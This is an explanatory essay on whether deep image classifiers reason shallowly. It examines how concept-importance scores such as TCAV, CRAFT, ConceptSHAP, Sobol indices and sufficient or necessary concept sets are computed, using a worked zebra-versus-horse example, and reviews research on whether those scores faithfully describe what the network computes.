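# Do Deep Image Networks Reason Shallowly? What Concept-Importance Findings Show and What They Mean for Reliability

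## The argument that deep image networks reason shallowly

An image network is a neural network that takes an image and returns a class, such as "zebra", or a description in words. Most research on how these networks reach their answers concerns image classifiers, which pick one class from a fixed list. Some of this research describes a classifier's decision using familiar concepts, such as "stripes" or "grass". These methods give each concept an importance score, which measures how much the concept contributes to the output under a stated procedure.

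Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, found ship photographs for which "harbour" alone was enough to keep the answer "ship". Some people conclude from findings like this that deep networks reason shallowly, and therefore that nobody should rely on them where a mistake could kill someone. "Reasoning" here means the process that leads from image to answer, and doesn't imply that a network thinks.

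### From pixels to a class

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the grid contains 150,528 numbers. These pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative value with zero. The results are the layer's activations for that image. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many labelled images until the network usually gives the correct class the highest score.

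The last layer is usually linear. It takes the activations *z* from the layer below and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class *k*:

logit_k = w_k · z + b_k

Here *w_k* is the list of weights for that class and *b_k* is a constant. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 5 for zebra, 3 for horse and 0 for ship become about 88%, 12% and under 1%.

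Canizales and colleagues describe the network as two parts, an encoder that turns the image into activations and a head that turns the activations into a class. When the head is linear, most of the computation happens in the encoder, because the head can only compute weighted sums of the activations.

### Concepts as directions

A layer with 512 activations represents each image as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Concept-importance research treats a concept as a direction in that space and assumes that the further an image's point lies in that direction, the more of the concept the image contains.

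*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the method that much later work builds on. To find the concept "striped" in a network, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing toward the striped side, represents the concept. Different importance methods then measure how the class score or the prediction changes when the amount of the concept changes.

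The idea that a concept is a direction remains a hypothesis, known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) lists its assumptions: there are many more directions than activations, the directions lie nearly at right angles to each other, and each image uses only a few of them. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions at a time, to look for such sets of directions. But Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a set can meet all three conditions and still match nothing a person would recognise. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) instead proposes that a concept is nearness to a landmark in the space. If something like that is right, scores that assume concepts are single directions measure the wrong thing at least some of the time.

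### Layers are not steps of reasoning

"Deep" in "deep network" refers to the number of layers. A network with a hundred layers could carry out a long analysis of a scene, or it could check for a colour early on and pass the result along more or less unchanged.

Work on network structure gives some reason to be careful here. In a residual network, a common design, each block adds its output to its input:

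y_i = y_{i−1} + f_i(y_{i−1})

Information can therefore go through a block or around it, so *n* blocks give 2^*n* routes from input to output. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single blocks from a trained 110-layer network and found no noticeable loss in performance for most of them. In an older 15-layer design without the bypasses, deleting any one layer reduced performance to chance. They also traced most of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, to routes only 10 to 34 layers deep. These routes are much shorter than the full 110 layers, but 34 layers is still a lot of processing.

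A related result comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and send them through a stack of similar blocks. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for trained models, each applying a few distinct blocks repeatedly. A stand-in with two distinct blocks recovered 96% of the accuracy of DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, on the ImageNet photograph benchmark, and one with three recovered 98%. The stand-ins run as many steps as the original but have fewer kinds of step. Using more distinct blocks can still improve accuracy. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) compared small transformers with 12 steps each, and accuracy was 0.681 with one block repeated 12 times and 0.782 with 12 different blocks.

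The number of layers does limit how many steps of inference a network can complete internally. According to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), which covers language models, a two-step inference needs at least two or three layers. But this limit is little evidence of how many steps a network uses for any particular decision.

The number of layers in a network doesn't show whether it reasons shallowly, and shallow reasoning has no agreed technical definition. *VBVR-Pro* (2026), a suite of visual reasoning tasks, computed the visual complexity of its tasks but had to rely on human annotators to judge their reasoning depth. Annotators compared two tasks at a time and chose the one that needed more reasoning, and in 17 of 150 pairs the verdict was inconsistent when the order of presentation changed. The depth of a task is also easier to judge than how deeply a network reasons when it does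 the task.

The related term "shortcut" has a similar problem. Loosely, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes the label correct. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) identify three formal definitions in use: a cue that fails when the data change, a cue with no causal link to the label, and a cue that tiny changes to the image can overturn. They add their own definition, under which any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut, provided the task has a fully correct feature to learn. Under that definition, the term does not distinguish an excellent but imperfect classifier from a poor one.

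### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Concept-importance scores correctly measure what a network's decisions depend on.
2. The decisions depend on few concepts, on simple concepts, on concepts without their arrangement, or on concepts irrelevant to the category.
3. To decide in that way is to reason shallowly.
4. Shallow reasoning fails when conditions change or when someone attacks the network.

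Therefore, deep image networks are unreliable for high-stakes use.

"Conditions change" refers to distribution shift, where the images a network is used on differ from those it was trained on, for example because they come from a new hospital or a different camera, or show snow. An attack deliberately alters an image, often too slightly for a person to notice, in a way that changes the network's answer.

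Experiments can test premises 1, 2 and 4. Premise 3 is a choice of words, and a risky one, because the "or" in premise 2 allows "shallow" to mean two different things. Suppose one experiment shows that a single concept is enough for a decision, and another shows that a classifier relying on grass misses cows on a beach. The first supports premise 2 in the sense of "few", and the second supports premise 4 in the sense of "irrelevant". If both are called "shallow", the conclusion seems to follow, although nobody has shown that the network in the first experiment relies on anything irrelevant, or that relying on few concepts causes failures. The argument works only if premises 2 and 4 are both true in the same sense of "shallow".

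The last step, from premise 4 to "unreliable for high-stakes use", also needs two further assumptions. Premise 4 covers only what happens when conditions change, so the argument must assume that conditions do change in that use or that an attacker has access to the images. It must also assume that testing would not catch the problem beforehand.

### Four senses of "shallow"

The senses need separate definitions.

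- Few concepts: the decision has a small sufficient set, meaning a small set of concepts that keeps the prediction unchanged when researchers erase all the others.
- Simple concepts: the decision rests on patterns such as colours, edges and textures. One yardstick is feature complexity, which is how late in the network a linear probe can first read the concept. A linear probe is a simple linear model that researchers train to read a quantity from a layer's activations.
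- Concepts used without their arrangement: the network registers which parts are present and ignores how they fit together, so that a face with the eyes below the mouth still counts as a face.
- Concepts irrelevant to the category: the concept tends to appear alongside the object but has no part in making the label correct.

A birdwatcher might see a small bird for half a second, notice one pale bar across the wing, and name the species. The decision used one simple concept, a pale stripe, so it is as shallow as a decision can be in the first sense and nearly so in the second. Yet the bar is part of the bird, and it counts only because of where it is, since a pale stripe over the eye might point to a different species. Few people would call this poor reasoning, because much of what birdwatchers spend years learning is which single mark separates two similar species.

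The network that identifies a ship from the harbour also uses one concept. That concept is presumably not simple, since a harbour is a whole scene of water, quays and masts. It is also irrelevant to the category, because a ship in mid-ocean is still a ship. The network therefore differs from the birdwatcher in the relevance of its concept, not in the number of concepts it uses.

Other combinations are easy to construct. A network that labels any striped surface a zebra uses a simple, relevant concept but not how it is arranged, so it will misclassify striped sofas. A network that identifies cows by adding up forty background cues (fence, hedge, mud, overcast sky) uses many concepts, all of them irrelevant, so counting its important concepts would wrongly suggest that it reasons deeply.

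The senses can also coincide in real networks, which may be why people conflate them. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) gave bird classifiers an easy colour cue by colouring the birds blue and the background regions red. Classifiers trained on these images usually showed much weaker interactions between image patches than classifiers trained on the original images. The experiment therefore combined an irrelevant cue, a simple cue and a loss of arrangement. It used one artificial dataset with a very strong colour cue, so it shows that the senses can coincide, but not how often they do.

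Relevance is also the hardest of the four to define, because it depends on what the label is for. A birdwatcher rightly uses habitat as well as wing bars. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, concede that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". They note that people, too, recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, but say that people cope much better than networks when those surroundings are missing.

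### Who disputes what

Researchers on shortcut learning accept nearly all of the argument, mainly where "shallow" means relying on irrelevant concepts. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. They compare a network that uses them to a student who learns a chapter by rote and does well on a multiple-choice exam, where the grade doesn't show whether the student understood the material. They advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score, though they also say that networks can acquire such abilities. More recently, *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026) found that vision models that did well on familiar kinds of scene failed on scenes with more objects, and traced the failure to shortcuts that models can learn when they process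 the entire image at once.

Critics of explanation methods dispute premise 1. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, see no good reason to expect networks to learn human concepts. They note that a neuron in a bird classifier may respond to wings, yet disabling it may barely change the predictions. There is also usually no known right answer to check an explanation against. If the scores are untrustworthy, however, that undermines reassuring scores as much as alarming ones. Freiesleben and König also do not defend the view that networks reason deeply. Part of their argument is that simple classification tasks offer shortcuts, so a network does not need abstract concepts.

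A third group doubts premise 2 because it finds layered structure inside networks. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people annotated about 6,600 features (meaning concepts) across all layers of three vision transformers. Colours and lines dominated the early layers, and object parts and whole objects appeared later. In the second layer of one transformer, curve detectors together covered every angle. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) traced particular behaviours of such networks to compact sets of connections. These findings are good evidence that the networks build complex concepts from simpler ones, but weaker evidence about what a given answer depends on, because a network can hold information without using it. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a probe of a model's activations identified the closer of two objects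 in 99.0% of a set of rendered images with conflicting cues, while the model answered correctly on 42.8%.

The remaining camp looks for evidence of reliability outside the network rather than inside it. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time, and that evidence of reliability can come from outside the algorithm, through tests, sound methods and expert scrutiny. On this view, the first three premises could all be true without settling whether to believe the network's output. Durán does not think high accuracy is enough on its own, however. His example is a network that sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with a reported accuracy of about 95%, which he thinks gives nobody grounds to believe that a person is a criminal.

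This dispute is unresolved in medicine. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical systems must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. Those who think explainability is unnecessary often compare such systems to drugs that doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. Their opponents reply that drug effects usually carry over from the trial to the clinic, while an image network can fail at another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen think open records of how developers built and tested a network can expose that weakness, but that a plausible explanation of its output might not.

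## How concept-importance scores are computed

Researchers compute concept importance in at least half a dozen ways, which can give different results for the same photograph, although the first premise of the argument treats it as a single quantity. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into finding concepts in a layer's activations and then scoring them.

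An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A network receives a photograph of a zebra in grassland, and the only other plausible answer is "horse". In the layer just below the logits, the photograph has a concept activation (the amount of a concept present) of 3 for stripes, 2 for grassland and 1 for mane. The margin is the zebra logit minus the horse logit, so a positive margin means the answer is "zebra":

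margin = (1.0 × 3) + (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) − 1.2 = 3.3

The weights 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 are the effects of one unit of each concept on the margin. The constant −1.2, the bias, makes "horse" the answer when none of the three concepts is present.

### Finding the concepts

In TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), introduced by Kim and colleagues, a person chooses each concept and supplies example photographs of it. Some experiments used only 30 examples from a search engine. The linear classifier that finds a concept's direction will find one for any set of photographs, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from chance. The direction also depends on whatever the chosen photographs share. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by closeness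 to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, which may reflect the suits and ties that CEOs wear.

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method meant to remove this limit. In the paper's experiments, ACE took 50 photographs of a class and split each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It resizes every segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network, and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group segments with similar activations. Then it discards segments that fit their group poorly. Almost every photograph of a police van includes asphalt, so the asphalt segments should form a tight group, while a patch of grass from a single photograph should be discarded. Each remaining group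 counts as a concept, and a person has to look at it and name it. People don't always agree on the name. When 30 participants described such groups in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

Clustering puts each segment in exactly one group, which is awkward for a segment that shows both a mane and stripes. In *CRAFT* (2023), Fel, Picard and colleagues allow mixtures. Their method collects the images that the network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, takes crops of them, and stacks the crops' activations into a table *A* with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller tables, *U* and *W*, whose product comes close to *A*:

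minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

This procedure is non-negative matrix factorisation. Each column of *W* is a concept direction, and each row of *U* gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. Because no entry can be negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, which tends to produce recognisable parts. For a new photograph, CRAFT keeps *W* fixed and solves for the amounts, which for the zebra would be 3, 2 and 1. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT can take the 10% of crops with the largest amounts of it and repeat the factorisation on their activations at an earlier layer, where the concept's components may still be separate.

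Fel, Boutin and colleagues show that k-means, non-negative factorisation and principal component analysis all solve the same approximation problem under different constraints. The choice of method affects which concepts are extracted. On ResNet50, a common image classifier, principal component analysis rebuilt the activations best, with a relative error of 0.54, against 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for k-means. But its components were the least stable when the data changed. Because it looks for the directions along which activations vary most, it can also miss a concept that is present in every image of a class, such as the head in photographs of dogs. None of these errors is small, and methods of this kind then score the rebuilt activations rather than the originals.

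Concepts can also come from text, without any example photographs. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that place a photograph and its caption close together in a shared space. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) uses that space to study a different image network. CLIP's text network turns several sentences about stripes into vectors, and their average becomes the concept vector. A linear map, fitted on ordinary photographs, converts the other network's activations into vectors in CLIP's space, where the angle between the image's vector and the concept vector measures how much of the concept is present. Canizales and colleagues used this method with lists of 150 to 300 concepts. It takes little work, but the vector for "stripes" comes from CLIP rather than from the network under study, so the result depends on how well the linear map fits.

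### Sensitivity and contribution

TCAV's score starts from a derivative. Let *f(x)* be the activations for image *x* at the chosen layer, *h_k* the function that turns those activations into the logit for class *k*, and *v* the concept direction, with length 1. Then

S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

The derivative is the rate at which the logit rises when a little more of the concept is added. For the zebra margin, it equals each concept's weight, which is 1.0 for stripes and 0.5 each for grassland and mane. Grassland and mane get equal scores, although the photograph contains twice as much grassland as mane, because the derivative doesn't depend on how much of a concept is already there.

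The TCAV score itself is the share of a class's images for which the derivative is positive:

TCAV = (images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all images of class k)

The score depends only on the sign of the derivative, not its size. With a linear last layer, the derivative is the same for every image, so all three concepts in the example would score 1. At earlier layers, the derivative varies from image to image, and the score can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Even there, a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image scores higher than one with a large positive effect on most of them.

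Two other scores take the amount into account. If *u_i* is the activation of concept *i* and *g* is the function from concept activations to the output, they are

gradient times activation: u_i × ∂g/∂u_i

deletion: g(u) − g(u with u_i set to 0)

Both methods give 3 for stripes, 1 for grassland and 0.5 for mane, or 67%, 22% and 11% of the total. Fel, Boutin and colleagues show that the two agree whenever a linear head directly follows the layer with the concepts. But the most important concept is not necessary for the answer here, since erasing stripes still leaves a margin of 0.3 in favor of "zebra".

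The percentages also depend on which output is measured. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026), a paper on video recognition, measures the effect of deletion as the fall in the probability of the correct class. If zebra and horse are the only classes, erasing stripes lowers the probability of "zebra" from 96% to 57%, while erasing grassland lowers it to 91% and erasing the mane to 94%. Stripes now account for 83% of the sum of the three drops instead of 67%, although the network has not changed.

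Erasing one concept at a time also doesn't separate the interactions between concepts, as *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* acknowledges. Suppose a network's output is the larger of two concept activations, and both are 2. Erasing either one alone leaves the output at 2, so both concepts score zero, even though erasing both reduces the output to zero.

Papers sometimes conflate sensitivity with contribution. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) ranks concepts by the gradient of the predicted class's probability but describes the ranking as showing how much each concept contributes to the decision. In the zebra example, a gradient would give grassland and mane the same score, although grassland contributes twice as much.

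Scores also differ in whether they measure a concept's importance for one class or for a choice between two. Suppose each unit of mane adds 2.0 to the zebra logit and 1.5 to the horse logit. Mane is then strong evidence for "zebra", but it adds only 0.5 to the margin between the two logits, because horses have manes too. For this reason, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) score concepts on the margin in *Contrastive Concept Importance*. They compared beagles with English foxhounds, which their network often confused. One concept from the beagle set pushed the answer towards "foxhound", and another mattered a lot for "beagle" in general but much less for telling the two breeds apart. An ordinary class score would have listed both as evidence for "beagle".

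### Scores that include interactions

CRAFT scores concepts with total Sobol indices, a tool from the study of how uncertain inputs affect a model's output. It multiplies each concept's activation by a random number between 0 and 1, a mask, and records how the output *Y* varies. For concept *i*, with *M_~i* standing for the masks of all the other concepts, the index is

S_i = E[Var(Y | M_~i)] / Var(Y)

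To estimate the index for stripes, one would hold the masks for grassland and mane fixed, vary the mask for stripes, and measure the variance of the output. One would then average this variance over many settings of the fixed masks and divide by the total variance. The result includes every interaction involving stripes. The zebra margin has no interactions, so each concept's variance is proportional to its squared contribution (9, 1 and 0.25), which gives indices of 88%, 10% and 2%. Squaring makes the largest concept look more dominant than it does under deletion. It also removes the sign, so a concept that counted against "zebra" would get the same index as one that counted equally strongly for it.

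A different way to handle interactions comes from game theory. In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) first define how complete a set of concepts *S* is:

η(S) = (accuracy using only S − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the full network − chance accuracy)

To find the accuracy using only the concepts in *S*, the researchers train a small network to turn the concept scores back into activations, then pass these through the rest of the original network. One of their classifiers sorted animals into 50 kinds with 90% accuracy, compared with 2% by chance. If a set of concepts allowed 80% accuracy, its completeness would be (0.80 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.89.

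Their score, ConceptSHAP, divides the completeness of the full set among its *m* concepts using Shapley values:

s_i = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S with i) − η(S) ]

This is the average amount that concept *i* adds to completeness when the concepts join in a random order. The scores add up to the total completeness, and a concept that never adds anything gets zero. The same method works for a single photograph if a set of concepts is worth 1 when the network still answers "zebra" with the other concepts removed, and 0 when it doesn't. Stripes, grassland and mane can join in six orders. Stripes tip the answer to "zebra" in four of them, and grassland and mane in one each, so the shares are 67%, 17% and 17%. Grassland and mane get equal shares because each tips the answer only when stripes are the only concept already present.

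Yeh and colleagues show why such a score is needed with an example where several concepts are each on or off, and the answer depends on whether an odd number of them are on. Knowing the state of all but one is no better than guessing, so every incomplete set has a completeness of 0. The full set has a completeness of 1, and Shapley values divide the credit equally among the concepts. A TCAV score might miss these concepts altogether, because the effect of each one depends entirely on the others.

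*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, notes that ConceptSHAP and TCAV mainly describe a network's behaviour over a whole dataset. Neither is designed to explain one photograph. Within a class, "important" can mean two things, which Fel, Boutin and colleagues call prevalence and reliability. A concept is prevalent if it is often the top concept in an image, and reliable if the network is usually right on those images. For lemons, the texture of the peel was the top concept in 90% of the images. When the top concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

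### Sufficient and necessary sets

Canizales and colleagues look for sets of concepts that decide the answer, rather than computing percentages. They look for both sufficient and necessary sets. A set is sufficient if erasing every other concept leaves the answer unchanged, and necessary if erasing all the concepts in the set, and no others, changes the answer.

A set of either kind is minimal if removing any concept from it would destroy the property. A minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest one. In the zebra example, the margin is 1.8 with stripes alone and 0.3 with grassland and mane together, but −0.2 with grassland alone and −0.7 with mane alone. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore {stripes} and {grassland, mane}.

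The minimal necessary sets are {stripes, grassland} and {stripes, mane}, since erasing either pair changes the answer to "horse". This use of "necessary" is slightly unusual, because no single concept in the example is necessary in the ordinary sense. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) states that the minimal necessary sets are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one member with every minimal sufficient set. Changing the answer requires removing a concept from every combination that could support it. Here that means erasing stripes, which removes {stripes}, and either grassland or mane, which breaks up {grassland, mane}.

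The sets show that the network would call a horse a zebra if the image had the same amounts of grassland and mane but no stripes, because the margin would be 0.3. The percentages (67%, 22%, 11%) don't reveal this weakness because they leave out the bias, and so don't show how much evidence the network needs.

Canizales and colleagues' full definition of sufficiency is stricter than the one above. It requires the network to give the same answer no matter which of the other concepts are kept, not only when all of them are erased. The two definitions agree if adding back a concept never moves the network's output away from its original answer. Canizales and colleagues assume that this holds, with some experimental support. The assumption would fail if the zebra wore a saddle that contributed −2.5 to the margin. {Stripes} would still meet the simpler definition, because the full photograph would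 give 0.8 and stripes alone 1.8. It would not meet the stricter one, because stripes and saddle together would give −0.7, which means "horse".

Finding the sets is hard because a list of 300 concepts has 2^300 subsets. One of the three search algorithms that Canizales and colleagues use never looks at sets of more than two concepts, so it can't show that a decision needs five. For correctly classified cars, another difficulty is the number of minimal sufficient sets, which averaged about 548 per image in one search. A single concept reported as sufficient may therefore be one of hundreds of ways to support the same answer. The results also depend on how the researchers erase a concept. One technique first rebuilds the activations from a few concepts, and this step alone often changed the answer of a network called VGG19.

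### What "important" can mean

For the same photograph and the same weights, the methods give these results:

| Score | Stripes | Grassland | Mane | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Effect of adding a little more |
| TCAV score | 1 | 1 | 1 | Share of images where adding more helps |
| Gradient times activation, or deletion | 67% | 22% | 11% | Share of the evidence for "zebra" |
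| Total Sobol index | 88% | 10% | 2% | Share of variation under random masking |
| Shapley value for keeping the answer | 67% | 17% | 17% | Average help in reaching "zebra" |

These numbers are all correct, but none of them shows that stripes are necessary. Ghorbani and colleagues define a concept as important if its presence is necessary for the right prediction, yet they measure importance with the TCAV score, which doesn't test necessity. They checked their rankings separately by adding and removing concepts.

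The relevant kind of importance depends on what "shallow" means. If it means using few concepts, the direct evidence is the size of the smallest sufficient set. A high percentage is not a substitute, since a concept could supply 67% of the evidence and still fall short of the threshold. Necessary sets show whether a decision has backup, which sufficient sets leave out. A decision that survives the loss of any two concepts has backup, even if one concept alone would have been enough.

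Importance scores do not measure whether a concept is simple. To test whether a network is "shallow" in this sense, researchers need a separate measure of simplicity, such as feature complexity, and a contribution score that measures how much the decision depends on the simple concepts. Deletion is a suitable contribution score. The derivative is less suitable because it can be large for a concept that the image hardly contains.

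These scores are nearly useless for showing whether a network uses the arrangement of concepts in an image. They treat a concept as an amount, and in convolutional networks, a common type of image network, CRAFT averages the activations over all positions in a crop before factorising them. Stripes on a zebra and stripes scattered around the frame could produce the same number. Sobol indices and Shapley values can detect that two concepts work together, but not that one has to be above the other. Testing whether arrangement matters requires moving the parts of the image.

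People have to judge whether a concept is irrelevant to the category, but deletion and necessary sets can show whether the answer depends on it. These tests have to be applied to many images, because the same weights can produce an answer that depends on the background in one image but not in another. In the original photograph, erasing grassland leaves a margin of 2.3, so the answer stays "zebra". If the zebra stood in deep shade and its stripes had an activation of only 0.5, the margin would be 0.8 before any deletion, and erasing grassland would change the answer to "horse".

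In CRAFT's best-known example, Fel, Picard and colleagues examined why a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". An ordinary heatmap showed which parts of the picture mattered but not what the network had detected there. CRAFT identified the two most influential concepts as "dirt", which is common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow from a driveway. The researchers suggest that the network misidentified the astronaut's trousers as ski pants, probably because its training images included no spacesuits.

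This is reasonable evidence that the network relied on concepts irrelevant to shovels, since dirt and trousers don't make something a shovel, but it isn't evidence that the network relied on few concepts. A ranking always has a top two, and Fel, Picard and colleagues don't report whether these two would have been sufficient, or whether erasing them would have changed the answer. The concept names may also mislead, because people chose them after looking at crops, and Fel, Picard and colleagues acknowledge that labelling a concept can introduce confirmation bias. CRAFT also builds its concepts for a class from images that the network assigns to that class. If it did so here, there was probably no concept for "spacesuit", and "ski pants" may only have been the closest match among things found near shovels.

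## Whether the scores describe what the network computes

The argument's first premise is that concept-importance scores correctly measure what a network's decisions depend on. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network actually computes. An explanation can look sensible without being faithful, because someone who expects a network to recognise zebras by their stripes will accept "stripes" whether or not the network used them. Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. Some try to rebuild the network's output from the explanation alone. Others change something that ought to make no difference, or create artificial images for which they know what a correct network must use.

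### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reason that if an explanation lists the concepts in an image and how much each one matters, a person with only that list should be able to work out the network's output. Their test does this with a linear formula:

estimated logit_i = Σ over concepts k of (α_ik × p_ik) + b_i

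Here *p_ik* is the amount of concept *k* in the image, *α_ik* is its importance for class *i*, and *b_i* is the network's own constant for that class. The formula requires no training. Kumar and Ahuja keep it simple because it represents the mental arithmetic that a reader of the explanation would have to do.

They then compare the estimates with the network's real output across all classes, as logits and as probabilities. The probability gap is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

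To check their test, Kumar and Ahuja applied it to three explanations of a ResNet50 that sorts photographs into 101 categories. The first was perfect by construction, because it used the weights of the network's last layer. The second kept the first one's concepts but gave them random importances. The third used random concepts as well as random importances. A sound measure should give the first explanation a perfect score and the others worse ones. They ran the same check on two earlier measures, one from ICE, which finds concepts by non-negative factorisation and scores them with TCAV, and one from ConceptSHAP.

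| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE: same top class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ConceptSHAP: same top class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| Linear formula: same top class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| Linear formula: probability gap | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure gave random importances a perfect score because it doesn't use them. It rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them to the last layer. ConceptSHAP's measure doesn't use importances either, and it trains a small network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activations. It gave random concepts a far higher score than the perfect explanation.

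*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can make up for meaningless concepts in networks that have to classify images through a layer of named concepts. A classifier trained on random directions did about as well as one trained on the same number of real concepts. If activations vary in only 20 independent ways, 20 random measurements are generally enough to recover them. High accuracy after this training shows that the information needed to classify the images is still there, but not that the concepts mean anything.

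Kumar and Ahuja next tested seven explanation methods on the same ResNet50, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder did best, with a probability gap of 0.195. ICE had a gap of 0.628, CRAFT 0.878 and ConceptSHAP 0.882, so the last two were about as far off as entirely random concepts. CRAFT still reproduced the network's top class for 90.6% of images, compared with 6.3% for ConceptSHAP. The appendix to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* repeats the comparison on two other classifiers. The sparse autoencoder again had the smallest gap, but its gap on one of them, VGG11, was 0.567.

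According to Kumar and Ahuja, part of the problem is that most of these methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. The "ship" concepts may describe ships well but still give meaningless results for an image of a zebra, which makes the estimated ship logit for that image inaccurate.

But a method can also fail this test because its scores measure something else. CRAFT's Sobol indices, for example, aren't meant to be weights. Using them that way for the invented zebra photograph gives (0.88 × 3) + (0.10 × 2) + (0.02 × 1) = 2.86, while the true contributions add up to 4.5. The TCAV scores, which are all 1, give 6. The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that readers can't recover the network's output from most of these explanations, but weaker evidence that the concepts are in the wrong order.

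### Problems with deleting concepts

Many papers test faithfulness by deleting the top-ranked concepts and checking whether the network's performance falls. Kumar and Ahuja reject these tests for two reasons.

First, no one knows how to delete a concept without changing anything else. Researchers usually set its activation to zero or paint the relevant pixels grey. If the directions for "grassland" and "green" overlap, removing one also removes some of the other. A grey patch over a zebra hides the stripes, but it also adds a grey shape with its own edges.

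Second, deletion can produce activations that no real photograph would produce, as may happen when a zebra's stripes are set to zero. A highly non-linear network can behave unpredictably on such activations, so its output may reveal little about how it processes real photographs. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work in which researchers hid a model's dependence on undesirable features from explanation methods by changing its behaviour only on unrealistic inputs.

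Both objections also apply to sufficient and necessary sets, because Canizales and colleagues define those sets by erasing concepts. The first objection applies at every layer, but the second is weaker at a linear last layer, which multiplies and adds in the same way whether or not its inputs are realistic. A finding that holds under several quite different ways of erasing a concept is less likely to be an artefact of one of them.

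### Different examples, different explanations

Many methods learn concepts from a probe dataset, a collection of images with labelled concepts that is usually separate from the network's training data. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains the same scene classifier using two standard probe datasets. The concepts that best predicted the answer "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink with the first dataset, but were plaything and road with the second.

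TCAV's concept directions also changed with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the two directions for each of 32 concepts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was 0.078, even though both sets of directions could pick out the concepts reasonably well. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, many different directions can separate the same photographs. The datasets also differed in content, with dogs in 12.0% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other, which may be why "dog" turned up in one explanation of "corn field".

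Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on drawings of coloured shapes, where they knew the correct concepts. Concept directions learned from visually different images were 98% accurate on those images but only 77% accurate on the drawings. A classifier trained to predict classes from these concepts still reached 100% accuracy, which hid the errors in the concepts. When the researchers replaced the classifier with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes, accuracy fell to 21%.

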